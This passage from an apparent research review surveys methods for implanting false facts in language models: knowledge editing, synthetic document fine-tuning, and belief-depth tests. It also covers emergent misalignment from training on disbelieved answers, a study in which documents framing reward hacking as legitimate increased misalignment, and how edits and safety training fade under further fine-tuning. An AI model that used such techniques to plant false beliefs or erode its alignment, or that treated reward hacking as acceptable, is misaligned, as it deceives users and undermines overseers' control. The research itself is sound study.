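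Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model in several ways. The "indirect" training in the table used questions that the model could answer only by combining the new fact with something it already knew. A copy of the model read a short background story about the new fact and answered each question. The model in training learned to give the same answers, mostly without seeing the story. One version learned only the final answers, and another also learned the reasoning that led to them. These are the results for the counterfactuals.

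| Method | Direct, no reasoning | Direct, with reasoning | Indirect, no reasoning | Indirect, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 7.4% |
| MEMIT | 93.2% | 28.9% | 12.8% | 11.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 99.3% | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| Indirect training, answers only | 98.6% | 72.3% | 89.0% | 43.6% |
| Indirect training, with reasoning | not tested | 97.9% | not tested | 83.0% |

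Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions produced a model that almost always stated the new fact but seldom used it. The same kind of training did far better on the realistic updates, scoring 86.5% on indirect questions. A plausible new fact evidently connects more easily with the rest of a model's knowledge, although the counterfactual questions were also harder, since some required up to four edited facts.

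The fall from 89.0% to 43.6% shows that reasoning can lead a model to reject an implausible claim. In one edit, Harry Kendall Thaw, an American heir who died in 1947, had been married to Vishal Bhardwaj, a living Indian film director. In its reasoning, the model first retrieved the marriage, then labelled it "fictional", reverted to the information it had before the edit and answered incorrectly. It had stored the edit and could retrieve it, but reasoning also brought up other information about Thaw that conflicted with it. The realistic updates caused no such conflict, and reasoning raised the same method's score on questions that combined several new facts from 71.9% to 99.0%.

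Training on reasoning traces largely prevented the reversals, perhaps because it taught the model to reason from the new fact to a conclusion. Scores dropped when Gao and colleagues replaced the background stories with bare one-line facts. Some of the training responses then included remarks that the user's fact conflicted with real-world knowledge but that the model had to go along with it. A model trained on such text learns to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

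Slocum and colleagues gave the same model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason about six claims implanted with synthetic documents, including two egregious ones, and saw no comparable collapse. The claims and tests were different, so the type of training may not explain the whole contrast. But the documents did more than teach the model a new answer, which is a likely reason the claims survived reasoning.

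A model's stored knowledge can also override a premise in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a causal premise and asked whether one event would cause another. Both models were at least 90% accurate when the premise agreed with their stored knowledge. Accuracy was between 60% and 75% when the premise added new information, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables. It fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the premise contradicted stored knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised accuracy on new information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions.

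This seems to conflict with the success of the prompted models in the belief-depth tests. Those models had long prompts written to be as persuasive as possible, whereas Yamin and colleagues supplied a single sentence. Their questions could also be hard to settle. In one, the model is told that excessive rain makes deserts expand and has to say whether such rain helps cacti grow. The intended answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts, but a desert that expands because of rain might be too wet for them.

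### Why varied documents do better

Synthetic documents can present a claim along with its consequences. For the Japanese case, they might include a timetable with daily Swedish lessons from a primary school in Osaka, regulations for station signs, and a review of a novel that won a prize for its Swedish prose. Learning to predict these texts trains the model to bring up Swedish when asked about Japanese schools, stations and novelists. This changes the values that many keys retrieve, rather than the value for a single key, as ROME does.

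Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and varying the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, a single prompt produced 40,000 paraphrases of the description of the false world. At the other, many prompts produced documents of many types on many topics. Greater diversity made little difference to how models answered direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved their performance on tests of indirect reasoning, which measure how well a model has connected the claim with its other knowledge.

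Every document in this experiment was new, unlike in the experiment on repeated documents, and only the range of situations changed. A developer who checked only direct answers would see no reason to prefer 40,000 varied documents to 40,000 paraphrases.

Replacing the invented people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them, had no effect on belief. Making the documents more realistic helped little, but stating the claim more clearly and removing contradictions with the described world helped substantially. The model seems to have accepted the claims because the documents reinforced them clearly and consistently, rather than because the sources looked trustworthy.

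The diversity experiment can't show whether the model needs to see the consequences themselves or only the claim in many settings. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that it needs the consequences. One of their comparison methods used the same procedure but trained on reworded direct questions. On counterfactuals without reasoning, this method scored 36.0% on indirect questions, while training on indirect questions scored 89.0%. When both methods also trained on reasoning and used it in the test, the scores were 60.8% and 83.0%. Rewording the test questions into unfamiliar forms hardly changed the second score, so the model hadn't merely learned a type of question.

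### When the right consequences are undefined

All these tests depend on someone knowing what a model should conclude from a false claim. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that often nobody knows this. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Philosophers have tried to settle such cases by asking which possible world is most similar to the actual one, but for many claims that question has no clear answer.

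The consequences of more drastic claims are harder to work out. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it would be unclear whether the Apollo astronauts had brought cheese back and told the public it was rock. Hase and colleagues point out that the consequences are hardest to work out for changes to core beliefs, which are the changes researchers would most like to test editing methods on.

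The objection applies to the example of Japan and Swedish. Perhaps Sweden colonised Japan in the seventeenth century, in which case schools, signs and novels might all be in Swedish. Or perhaps parliament changed the law last year, and everyone still speaks and writes Japanese. A model that accepts the edit but still describes Tokyo's street signs as Japanese could be right. Some of the failures in tests of ripple effects may be reasonable answers to questions the edit didn't settle.

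Edits fail to spread correctly even when the right consequences are known, so the objection can't explain all the failures. Hase and colleagues generated sentences from a database of facts, trained a language model on them from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. They used the Bayesian model to calculate the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these.

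A fuller description of the change removes some of the uncertainty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the facts that stay fixed during an edit its "deduction anchor". If a model learns only that one city is near another in a different country, it can keep the first city's location fixed or the second's, but not both. When they put statements like this in the prompt and asked which country the first city was in, models became less certain of their answers. In a second experiment, they replaced bare counterfactual facts with descriptions of events that could have brought them about, and a Llama 2 model became more certain when it answered related questions. This suggests that the descriptions narrowed the possibilities, though it doesn't show that the model's answers were correct.

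The world descriptions used in synthetic document fine-tuning go further by settling some of a claim's consequences in advance. A description of Swedish-speaking Japan would have to specify whether the language came from a colony or only a law, and every document would follow that choice. The description also gives the judge a standard for grading the model's answers.

This answers the objection only in part, because no description covers everything. It works well for the golf claim, where a few paragraphs can explain why Johnson stayed and nothing else about the world has to change. For cubic gravity, the description can stipulate that the Earth's year keeps its length, but it can't make the orbits stable. Under an inverse cube law, a slight disturbance to a circular orbit would send a planet spiralling towards the Sun or away from it. A model that has learned enough mechanics can derive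 this contradiction even if none of the documents mention it.

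## Stating a claim without believing it

A model may keep stating an implanted claim that still conflicts with its other knowledge. Suppose a model has been trained to write that Britain voted in 2016 to stay in the European Union. It asserts this without believing it if its answers state the claim but other measures, such as a truth probe or the probabilities it gives to multiple-choice options, still favour the real result.

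A model's answers alone don't show that it is stating a claim without believing it, because the same answers can arise in three other cases. A model that never learned how Britain voted might give the wrong result out of ignorance, but then measures other than its answers would have favoured neither result before training. A model playing a character gives the wrong result because the context calls for it, and usually returns to the real one when the context changes. If the model has changed its belief, the other measures favour the new claim too. Churina and colleagues report that continued pretraining on false texts can do this, overwriting a model's internal representation of a fact as well as its answers.

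Role-play shows how much a model's statements can differ from its beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on answers in character. When challenged, the models seldom defended the errors of the character's time, but they defended 64.9% of the statements from that time that are still accepted today, so they weren't simply giving way to any challenge. They often withdrew an error while staying in character. The probe readings also helped predict which errors a model would defend. Models defended about 27% of the errors that scored one standard deviation above average on the probe, compared with 7% of those that scored one standard deviation below.

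### Training on more and more wrong answers

Training a model to state claims it doesn't believe may affect its behavior far beyond those claims. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on harmless answers can do the same if the model believes they are false.

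The researchers used questions from four subjects: mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They instructed the model, in a system prompt, to answer each question wrongly. The model then rewrote each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the versions into five levels. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a smaller model said Madrid at level 1, London at level 3 and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" at level 5. The researchers then removed the system prompts and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on the questions and answers for each level and subject. They also fine-tuned on correct answers as a control.

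The researchers measured misalignment with two sets of questions unrelated to the training. One comes from the study that first described emergent misalignment and includes questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The other comes from the UK AI Security Institute. For the models trained on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In every subject, misalignment correlated strongly with how firmly the original model had disbelieved the training answers (above 0.8 on the first question set and above 0.7 on the second). The models kept most of their general ability, so broad damage is an unlikely explanation. A smaller Qwen model and Gemma-4-31B showed the same relationship.

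However, training on more obvious errors doesn't always cause more misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on subtly or obviously wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and mathematics. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment. This may be partly because the scoring excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Much of the wrong advice was also harmful, so the harm may have mattered more than the degree of error.

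### Three measures that disagree

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared three measures of each model's beliefs, using new questions on the subject the model had been trained on.

| Measure | What it records | Result as training answers become more wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | The answer the model writes | About as wrong as the training answers |
| Multiple choice | Probabilities of the true answer and five wrong ones, averaged over different orders | The true answer stays ahead |
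| Truth probe | How well the probe's scores separate true answers from wrong ones | True and wrong answers become harder to tell apart |

The researchers call this disagreement internal inconsistency. It grew with wrongness, as misalignment did, and they suggest that it causes the misalignment.

But the multiple-choice result has a simpler explanation. The models were trained to write wrong answers, not to choose a letter from a list. This training may not have carried over to the multiple-choice format, much as the gravity model used the inverse cube law in calculations but rejected it in a critique. The models' answers would still conflict across contexts, but a model need not represent an answer as false while writing it.

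The probe result fits even less well with the idea that the model knows its answers are false, because the probe moved towards the wrong answers. But as with other probes, the change may only reflect that training made the wrong answers more probable.

### One false fact at a time

Developers rarely train a model on thousands of absurd answers, but they do update single facts. For a second experiment, the researchers collected 20 recent or well-known facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly believed. They dropped the other eight, which concerned events after the training cutoff, because the model had no true belief about them to overturn.

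For each fact, the model answered 120 questions, such as "What changed for the UK after the 2016 EU referendum?" It did so under two kinds of system prompt. One contained instructions to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, always on the basis of a stated false claim, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false. The other described a world in which the claim was true, including what had followed from it, and included a statement that the model knew this. As before, the researchers removed the prompts before fine-tuning, so any difference between the trained models had to come from the wording and content of the answers.

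The researchers then measured how much of the original belief was left. Surviving belief in the true fact is

(*m*_true − *m*_false) / *s*

where *m*_true and *m*_false are the trained model's average probe scores for statements of the true fact and of the implanted claim, and *s* is the standard deviation of its scores on unrelated prompts. With invented scores of 2.4 for "Leave won", 0.9 for "Remain won" and an *s* of 1, surviving belief is 1.5. If the score for "Remain won" rises to 3.0, it is −0.6, which means the false claim has overtaken the true one.

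All the models trained on the instructed answers stated their false claims, but those that kept more of their belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on the first question set and 0.77 on the second. Training on the Pluto claim produced more misalignment than the surviving belief predicted, and the 0.96 appears to exclude that fact. With only twelve facts, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true value between about 0.35 and 0.93.

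The answers written from a coherent world did less harm for 11 of the 12 facts. The exception was a fact about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, for which the two versions did equally badly on the second question set but not on the first. Most models trained on the coherent version ended with surviving belief below zero, so by this measure they had accepted the false claim.

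The two experiments are hard to reconcile if the probe measures belief. In the first, the probe was worst at separating true answers from wrong ones in the models trained on the most extreme errors, which were also the most misaligned. In the second, the most misaligned models were those in which the probe still ranked the truth well above the falsehood. Both results can be called internal inconsistency, but the conflict differs. The models' generated text conflicted with their multiple-choice answers in the first experiment and with the probe's ranking in the second.

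### Does disbelief cause the misalignment?

The researchers measured surviving belief after training and did not assign it at random, so another property of the facts could explain both the surviving belief and the misalignment. The two framings differed most for textbook subjects (Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean) and hardly at all for several news items, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize in Literature. A false claim about a textbook subject contradicts more of the model's existing beliefs, but it may also look more like nonsense or a deliberate lie. Either resemblance could encourage misalignment regardless of what the model believed after training.

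Comparing two framings of the same fact avoids this problem, but the framings differ in more than belief. An instruction to answer "incorrectly" may leave traces in the answers. A simple classifier based on word counts told the two kinds of answer apart with 89.3% accuracy, although this fell to 59.6% on a fact it hadn't seen. For all seven facts checked, the instructed answers also produced activations closer to those associated with sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. Misalignment was higher after the instructed answers even at the same level of surviving belief, so belief as the probe measures it can't be the only thing that affects misalignment.

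For each false fact, a safety filter flagged at most 2.25% of the answers and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged at least three quarters of a set of bad medical or financial advice. Visibly harmful content therefore does not explain the result, and a developer who screened the training data only for harm would have had no warning.

A rival explanation is that training brings out a character the model already contains. The OpenAI team compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training it on wrong advice and found a feature they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the trained models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar effects in four open models. Adjusting a single feature could make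 aligned models misaligned at rates of up to 62% and bring misaligned ones back close to normal.

This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the features directly. But it concerns a later step in the process, and disbelief could still play a role. If a model represents an answer as false, learning to give that answer confidently may strengthen whatever it has learned about dishonest characters. In the models trained by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, the traits that increased most were dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. On this account, though, the disbelief during training may be what matters, and the belief that survives training may only be a sign of how strong that disbelief was.

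Misalignment could also affect the belief measurements. Sturgeon and colleagues tested models that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. In the Llama model, false statements that denied or defended historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the probe scale from false (0) to true (1), more than five times the rise for period errors in the fine-tuned characters. The model defended false statements on sensitive and neutral topics 56% of the time. Its truth direction had also changed so much that the researchers fitted a new probe. The model hadn't been trained on these claims, so the result doesn't contradict *Knowingly Wrong*. But it shows that a probe reading taken after training may partly result from the misalignment it is meant to explain.

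*Shallow Beliefs* comes closest to a causal test, though in a related setting. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of solving the task) as a legitimate way to help developers find weaknesses. The model endorsed this view, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate. They then taught the model to hack through reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. If the belief had removed the conflict between hacking and good behaviour, the model should have stayed aligned.

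The model trained on the documents became more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without them. Its scores on a combined measure ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Stating in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable did prevent the misalignment in models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Perhaps the model only stated the implanted belief without holding it, even though the belief passed the usual tests, or perhaps the protection doesn't come from belief. The documents also caused some misalignment on one test before the model had learned to hack. In addition, a belief about acceptable conduct may work differently from a factual belief about a referendum.

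To settle the question, researchers would have to vary belief while keeping the training answers the same. They could use synthetic documents to implant the false referendum result in a random half of many copies of a model. The other half would get the same number of documents about an unrelated false claim, to control for damage done by the documents themselves. They would then train every copy on the same answers stating that Remain had won. If disbelief causes misalignment, the copies that already accepted the claim should end up less misaligned than the others.

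Two simpler tests of this theory would help. If disbelief rather than falsehood causes the misalignment, then training a model on real news that it finds too surprising to believe should misalign it too. Training a model to state a historical figure's errors should also misalign it, unless a clear role makes the statements harmless. The training format also matters. *Knowingly Wrong* covers only fine-tuning on questions and answers, and Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably misalign models, whereas question-and-answer pairs made from the same material did. Training on synthetic documents may therefore not misalign models in this way.

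### Losing track of what is real

Synthetic documents have a different side effect. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained Qwen3-14B on documents about AI systems with unusual habits, such as promoting themselves. The documents mentioned invented organisations and products. Afterwards, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, although the documents weren't about him.

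The researchers call this reality drift. They measure it with the real-or-fictional question that Sutradhar and Roger borrowed from them, using the formula

*p* = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

Before training, *p* averaged 87 percentage points higher for real things than for made-up ones the model had never read about. After training, the gap was 31 points. In Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 78 to 23. This problem concerns whether a thing exists, so it is separate from the blurring of true and false statements found in the smaller Llama 3 models.

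Reality drift can occur even when the training documents contradict nothing the model knows, as may be the case with documents about an invented company. Nutter and colleagues suspect that the documents disrupt what the model learned when it became an assistant. To avoid this, they use a method they call grafting, in which they train an adapter on the version of the model that has only been pretrained, then add it to the finished assistant. The table shows averages across five false claims for Qwen3-14B, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Decisiveness" measures how strongly the model prefers one option to another across many pairs, where 0 means it is equally likely to choose either option in every pair.

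| Model | Belief in the false claim | Gap between real and made-up | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 10 | 87 | 65 |
| Assistant trained on the documents | 93 | 67 | 31 |
| Same training, stopped earlier | 84 | 60 | 33 |
| Grafted | 82 | 81 | 60 |

The grafted model believed the claims almost as strongly as the one whose training stopped early, but suffered far less damage. When Nutter and colleagues added documents about one of the unusual AI systems to training before the model became an assistant, it came to believe in the invented things with almost no drift. A false belief can therefore be implanted without much of this damage. The tag many researchers put at the start of synthetic documents also reduces the damage. In Qwen3-14B, it cut the average probability that made-up things were real from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant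 to teach.

Some of the drift may be models stating claims without believing them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, training on one false claim raised the average probability that invented things were real from 0.008 to 0.343, while the figure for real things stayed near 0.95. But when Nutter and colleagues applied truth probes to their Qwen models, the average reading for invented things rose only from 45% to 50%. The gap between real and invented things shrank mostly because the reading for real things fell from 76% to 60%. The models' willingness to call invented things real therefore grew much more than the probe readings for those things did.

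## Why changes fade under further training

An implanted claim that passes every test of belief depth may still disappear when someone trains the model on something else. Developers often fine-tune the same model several times, first to follow instructions, then to refuse dangerous requests, then to do a particular company's work. Losing the claim is unsurprising if a later round contradicts it, but models also lose claims and habits that do not appear in the later data, which is harder to explain.

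*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes such losses to elasticity, a tendency of fine-tuned models to return towards their pretraining distribution when trained further. The paper studies alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing harmful requests. But its argument depends only on amounts of data, so it should apply equally to implanted claims.

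### The elasticity theory

The argument treats training as data compression and has four steps.

1. A model that predicts text can also compress it. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. This is the training loss measured in bits. The compression rate γ of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length, so a lower γ means better prediction.
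2. The theory treats the trained model as a single code for all its training data. Each dataset becomes a tree whose branches are possible texts, cut off at the depth that a model of that size can capture. The probability of a branch in the combined tree is an average over the datasets, weighted by their sizes.
3. To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues define a normalised compression rate, log *M* − γ, where *M* is the number of end points in the dataset's cut-off tree.
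4. They then consider a large dataset *D*₁ (pretraining), a small one *D*₂ (alignment) and a much smaller one *D*₃ (further training). Their theorem concerns what happens as *D*₃ grows. The normalised rate changes faster for *D*₂ than for *D*₁, by a factor proportional to |*D*₁|/|*D*₂|, the ratio of their sizes.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness. The stretch is the change in KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those of the dataset:

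*F* ∝ |*D*| · Δ*KL*

Suppose a model learned from 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 10 million tokens of alignment data, a ratio of a million to one. If further training moves the model away from the alignment data by 0.5 units of KL divergence, it should move the model away from the pretraining data by only 0.0000005 units. The model would lose much of its alignment, while its knowledge of language and the world would stay almost the same.

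However, taken literally, the theorem implies the opposite of the decay it is meant to explain. Ji and colleagues write that a smaller normalised rate means better compression, but under their definition a larger one does. The theorem has both rates rising, so it implies that a little unrelated data improves the compression of both datasets, especially the smaller one. This can happen in the formal model because unrelated data slightly reduce the large dataset's influence on the average. The inverse relation to size doesn't depend on the direction of the effect, but the claim that alignment gets worse has to be supported by experiments.

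### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues distinguish two effects, resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution, which makes it harder to train the model away from that distribution than back towards it. Rebound means that the further fine-tuning has moved a model, the more quickly training in the opposite direction undoes the change.

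To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. Then they trained the first checkpoint on the third one's answers (forward) and the third on the first one's answers (back). The table gives the training loss in each direction.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B, back / forward | Llama 2 13B, back / forward | Llama 3 8B, back / forward |
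|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.167 / 0.235 | 0.184 / 0.235 | 0.234 / 0.259 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.201 / 0.254 | 0.183 / 0.243 | 0.239 / 0.290 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.285 / 0.288 | 0.246 / 0.261 | 0.228 / 0.271 |

The loss was lower going back in all nine cases and in the 18 comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints, though some of those differences were tiny. But the two directions used different texts. If the first checkpoint's answers are simpler or more uniform than the third's, any model would predict them more easily. To rule this out, the researchers would have to subtract each checkpoint's loss on its own answers.

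In a test of rebound, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive examples were favourable film reviews or safe answers, and the negative ones were unfavourable reviews or unsafe answers. Models with more positive training had better scores before the negative training, but lost them faster and ended up worse than the others. The decline then slowed. The same pattern appeared when the negative examples came first, so it isn't limited to good behaviour.

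A steeper fall alone would be weak evidence, because a model with a higher score has further to fall. The more surprising result is that the models with the most positive training ended up with the lowest scores. If each model behaved like a simple spring, returning to the same starting point at a speed proportional to its distance from it, the scores would converge without crossing.

Rebound was also stronger in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues take the TinyLlama result as support for the idea that more pretraining data pulls a model more strongly back towards its earlier state. But Springer and colleagues found that models with long pretraining are fragile. That fragility would produce the same result without any such pull, since changes that damage a fragile model can also damage what it learned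 most recently.

### What a single code leaves out

The theorem describes a model that learns all its data at once, whereas real models learn pretraining data first and alignment data later. Suppose that 90% of replies to a certain kind of harmful request comply in the pretraining data and none do in the alignment data, and that such requests are equally common in both. If there is a million times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a model that learned both together would comply 89.99991% of the time, so the alignment data would have made practically no difference. Real fine-tuning changes behaviour because it comes last, so the theory can't describe the aligned model whose loss of alignment it is supposed to explain.

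The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent, meaning that knowing how likely a text is in one doesn't help predict how likely it is in another. Real datasets share grammar, topics and facts. For beliefs, the relation between datasets is often what matters most, since documents about cubic gravity contradict what some textbooks in the pretraining data say about gravity but agree with the rest of their content.

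A third assumption concerns how probability is spread over texts. Ji and colleagues assume that it follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are far more likely than the rest, and they name this as the theory's main limitation. If *x* is a text's probability relative to the average, the assumed density is

*f*(*x*) = α*c*^α / *x*^(α+1) for *x* ≥ *c*, and zero below *c*

The average of *x* has to be 1, so *c* = 1 − 1/α. The proof needs a large α, and with α = 10, no text in the tree could be less than 90% as likely as the average text. But in real language, nearly every possible string of words is gibberish with a probability close to zero, and alignment training works by making certain answers very unlikely.

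Even if all three assumptions held, the theory couldn't explain why the golf claim took hold better than the gravity claim. Slocum and colleagues used the same model and about 20 million tokens for each, so the ratio of pretraining data to new data was the same. The theory might explain the difference if it counted only the pretraining texts that bear on each claim. To use invented figures, if pretraining included 2 million tokens about Dustin Johnson's choice and 20 billion that use the inverse square law, the new documents would outweigh the golf texts ten to one, but the gravity texts would outweigh the new documents a thousand to one.

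This repaired version amounts to the claim that the pretraining consensus is stronger for gravity, and it needs a rule for counting texts that rely on the law without stating it. It also predicts that common facts are harder to change than specialised ones, but Churina and colleagues found the opposite. It is unknown whether the golf claim would also outlast the gravity claim under further training.

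### Do lost edits give way to the old answer?

Researchers can directly test whether a knowledge edit survives by editing a fact, fine-tuning the model on unrelated material and asking about the fact again. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran this test in 254 configurations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows the share of 1,000 edits that worked before and after fine-tuning on mostly multiple-choice common-sense questions.

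| Model | Editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Averaged across all numbers of edits on this set of facts, the success rate fell by 29% of its original value after LoRA and 38% after full fine-tuning. But the losses varied widely. Full fine-tuning on the same questions left nearly all the edits to GPT-J in place but removed four fifths of the MEMIT edits to Llama 2, a difference that the amount of new data can't explain. Losses were generally greater with more edits. With 10,000 MEMIT edits, the success rate in GPT-J fell from 96.6% to 66.5% after LoRA.

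Cheng and colleagues also read individual answers to see what replaced the lost edits. One edit had changed the workplace of the French engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered London. They conclude that a model often gives a more common word of the same kind instead of returning to its original answer. Edits that survived tended to have common words as their targets, such as "English" or "piano". Some edits that had failed at first worked after fine-tuning. One was meant to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, but the edited model answered "United States" and gave the intended answer only after fine-tuning.

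This finding rests on a few examples rather than a count of how often each outcome occurs. Cheng and colleagues print three lost edits. In one, the model answered London; in another, it returned to the original answer (India, for where an Indian television series was created); and in the third, it produced a word from the question. One of their two test sets could also miss replacements like London, because it counts an edit as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the original. If Philadelphia were still more probable than Paris, the edit would pass even though the model had answered London.

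Even so, the examples show that a model can lose a new belief without recovering the old one. The model that answered London had never given that answer before. Perhaps the edit had damaged the link between Cars and Paris, so that when fine-tuning disrupted the edit too, only a general expectation of a large European city remained.

Edits can also fade when fine-tuning leaves the weights that hold them unchanged. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers of Llama 2 that AlphaEdit hadn't changed, the success rate of 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 60%, compared with 58% when they trained only the edited layers. Changes in earlier layers can alter the key that "Laurent Cars" produces, and changes in later layers can alter what the model does with the value it retrieves. Cheng and colleagues also report that 91% of the edits still worked after they trained all layers together, but in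 their main results the figure for the same combination is between 52% and 57%. Their claim that training only some layers removes more edits than training all of them is therefore doubtful.

### How new data act on old behaviour

Elasticity treats further training as a disturbance of a certain size and ignores its content. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead calculate how each training step changes a model's behaviour. Let *S* be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. If every answer is a single token and training on one token has no side effects on others, a step with learning rate η changes *S* by about

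Δ*S* = η · *S*(1 − *S*) · [*drive* − *S* · *C*₊ + (1 − *S*) · *C*₋]

The drive is the similarity of the new data to the model's aligned answers minus their similarity to its other answers. Huang and colleagues call the remaining two terms in the brackets the rebound force. *C*₊ measures how concentrated the aligned answers are, as the sum of their squared probabilities given that the model answers in an aligned way. *C*₋ is the same measure for the other answers.

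Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, always in the same words, so *C*₊ is 1. It complies 10% of the time, in ten equally likely ways, so *C*₋ is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. If the new data resemble neither kind of answer, the drive is zero and the bracket equals −0.9 + 0.01, or −0.89. If the model instead spread its refusals evenly over ten wordings, *C*₊ would be 0.1 and the bracket −0.08, so the refusals would fade about eleven times more slowly. Training on other text lowers the scores of whatever the model currently predicts, and lowers them most where the probability is most concentrated.

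This formula does not include the pretraining distribution. When *C*₊ and *C*₋ are equal, the rebound force is zero at *S* = 0.5, whatever the model did before fine-tuning. So although Huang and colleagues take the word "rebound" from Ji and colleagues, their force pushes a model away from concentrated predictions. Whether the model returns to its old behaviour depends on the new data and on what else it has learned.

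For real models, the formula includes a kernel, *K*, which measures how much a training step on one piece of text changes the model's scores on another. The drive then depends on how strongly *K* couples the new data to the old behaviour. Training on new documents can weaken a behaviour they never mention if it changes the same weights in the wrong direction. On this account, further training on documents about ordinary orbital mechanics should weaken the cubic gravity claim faster than training on the same number of cake recipes, even if no document states Newton's law. Huang and colleagues didn't test factual claims, but one of Cheng and colleagues' results fits this prediction. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of questions rich in facts about people and places, 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J had a success rate of 75.6%, compared with 89.9% after fine-tuning on the common-sense questions.

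Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about concentration by training Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B separately on four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests: one fixed sentence, ten stock refusals, ordinary refusals written by another model, and those refusals rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on less varied answers became unsafe faster in the next round of training, whether it used harmful answers or ordinary instructions. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents helped implanted claims spread to indirect questions. By this account, such documents might also make the claims last longer.

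In a second set of experiments, the researchers looked for traces of training that had apparently worn off. They trained models on one kind of answer, reversed the change until the models' scores returned to the starting level, then repeated the first training. Models that had received more of the first training relearned faster. For safe answers in Gemma, the average log-probability per token of the original training texts was −1.38 before any of this training. After 1,024 steps of training and a reversal, it was still −1.04, which means tokens were about 40% more probable on average than at the start. After 128 steps and a reversal, it was −1.15.

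The behaviour had returned to its old level, but the model still differed from its old state. Some of the difference may come from the reversal itself, since the safe and unsafe answers responded to the same kinds of request. That wouldn't easily explain why more initial training left a larger trace, unless undoing it also took a longer reversal. Huang and colleagues found the same for misaligned behaviour, which a few steps of harmful training could bring back after benign training had removed it.

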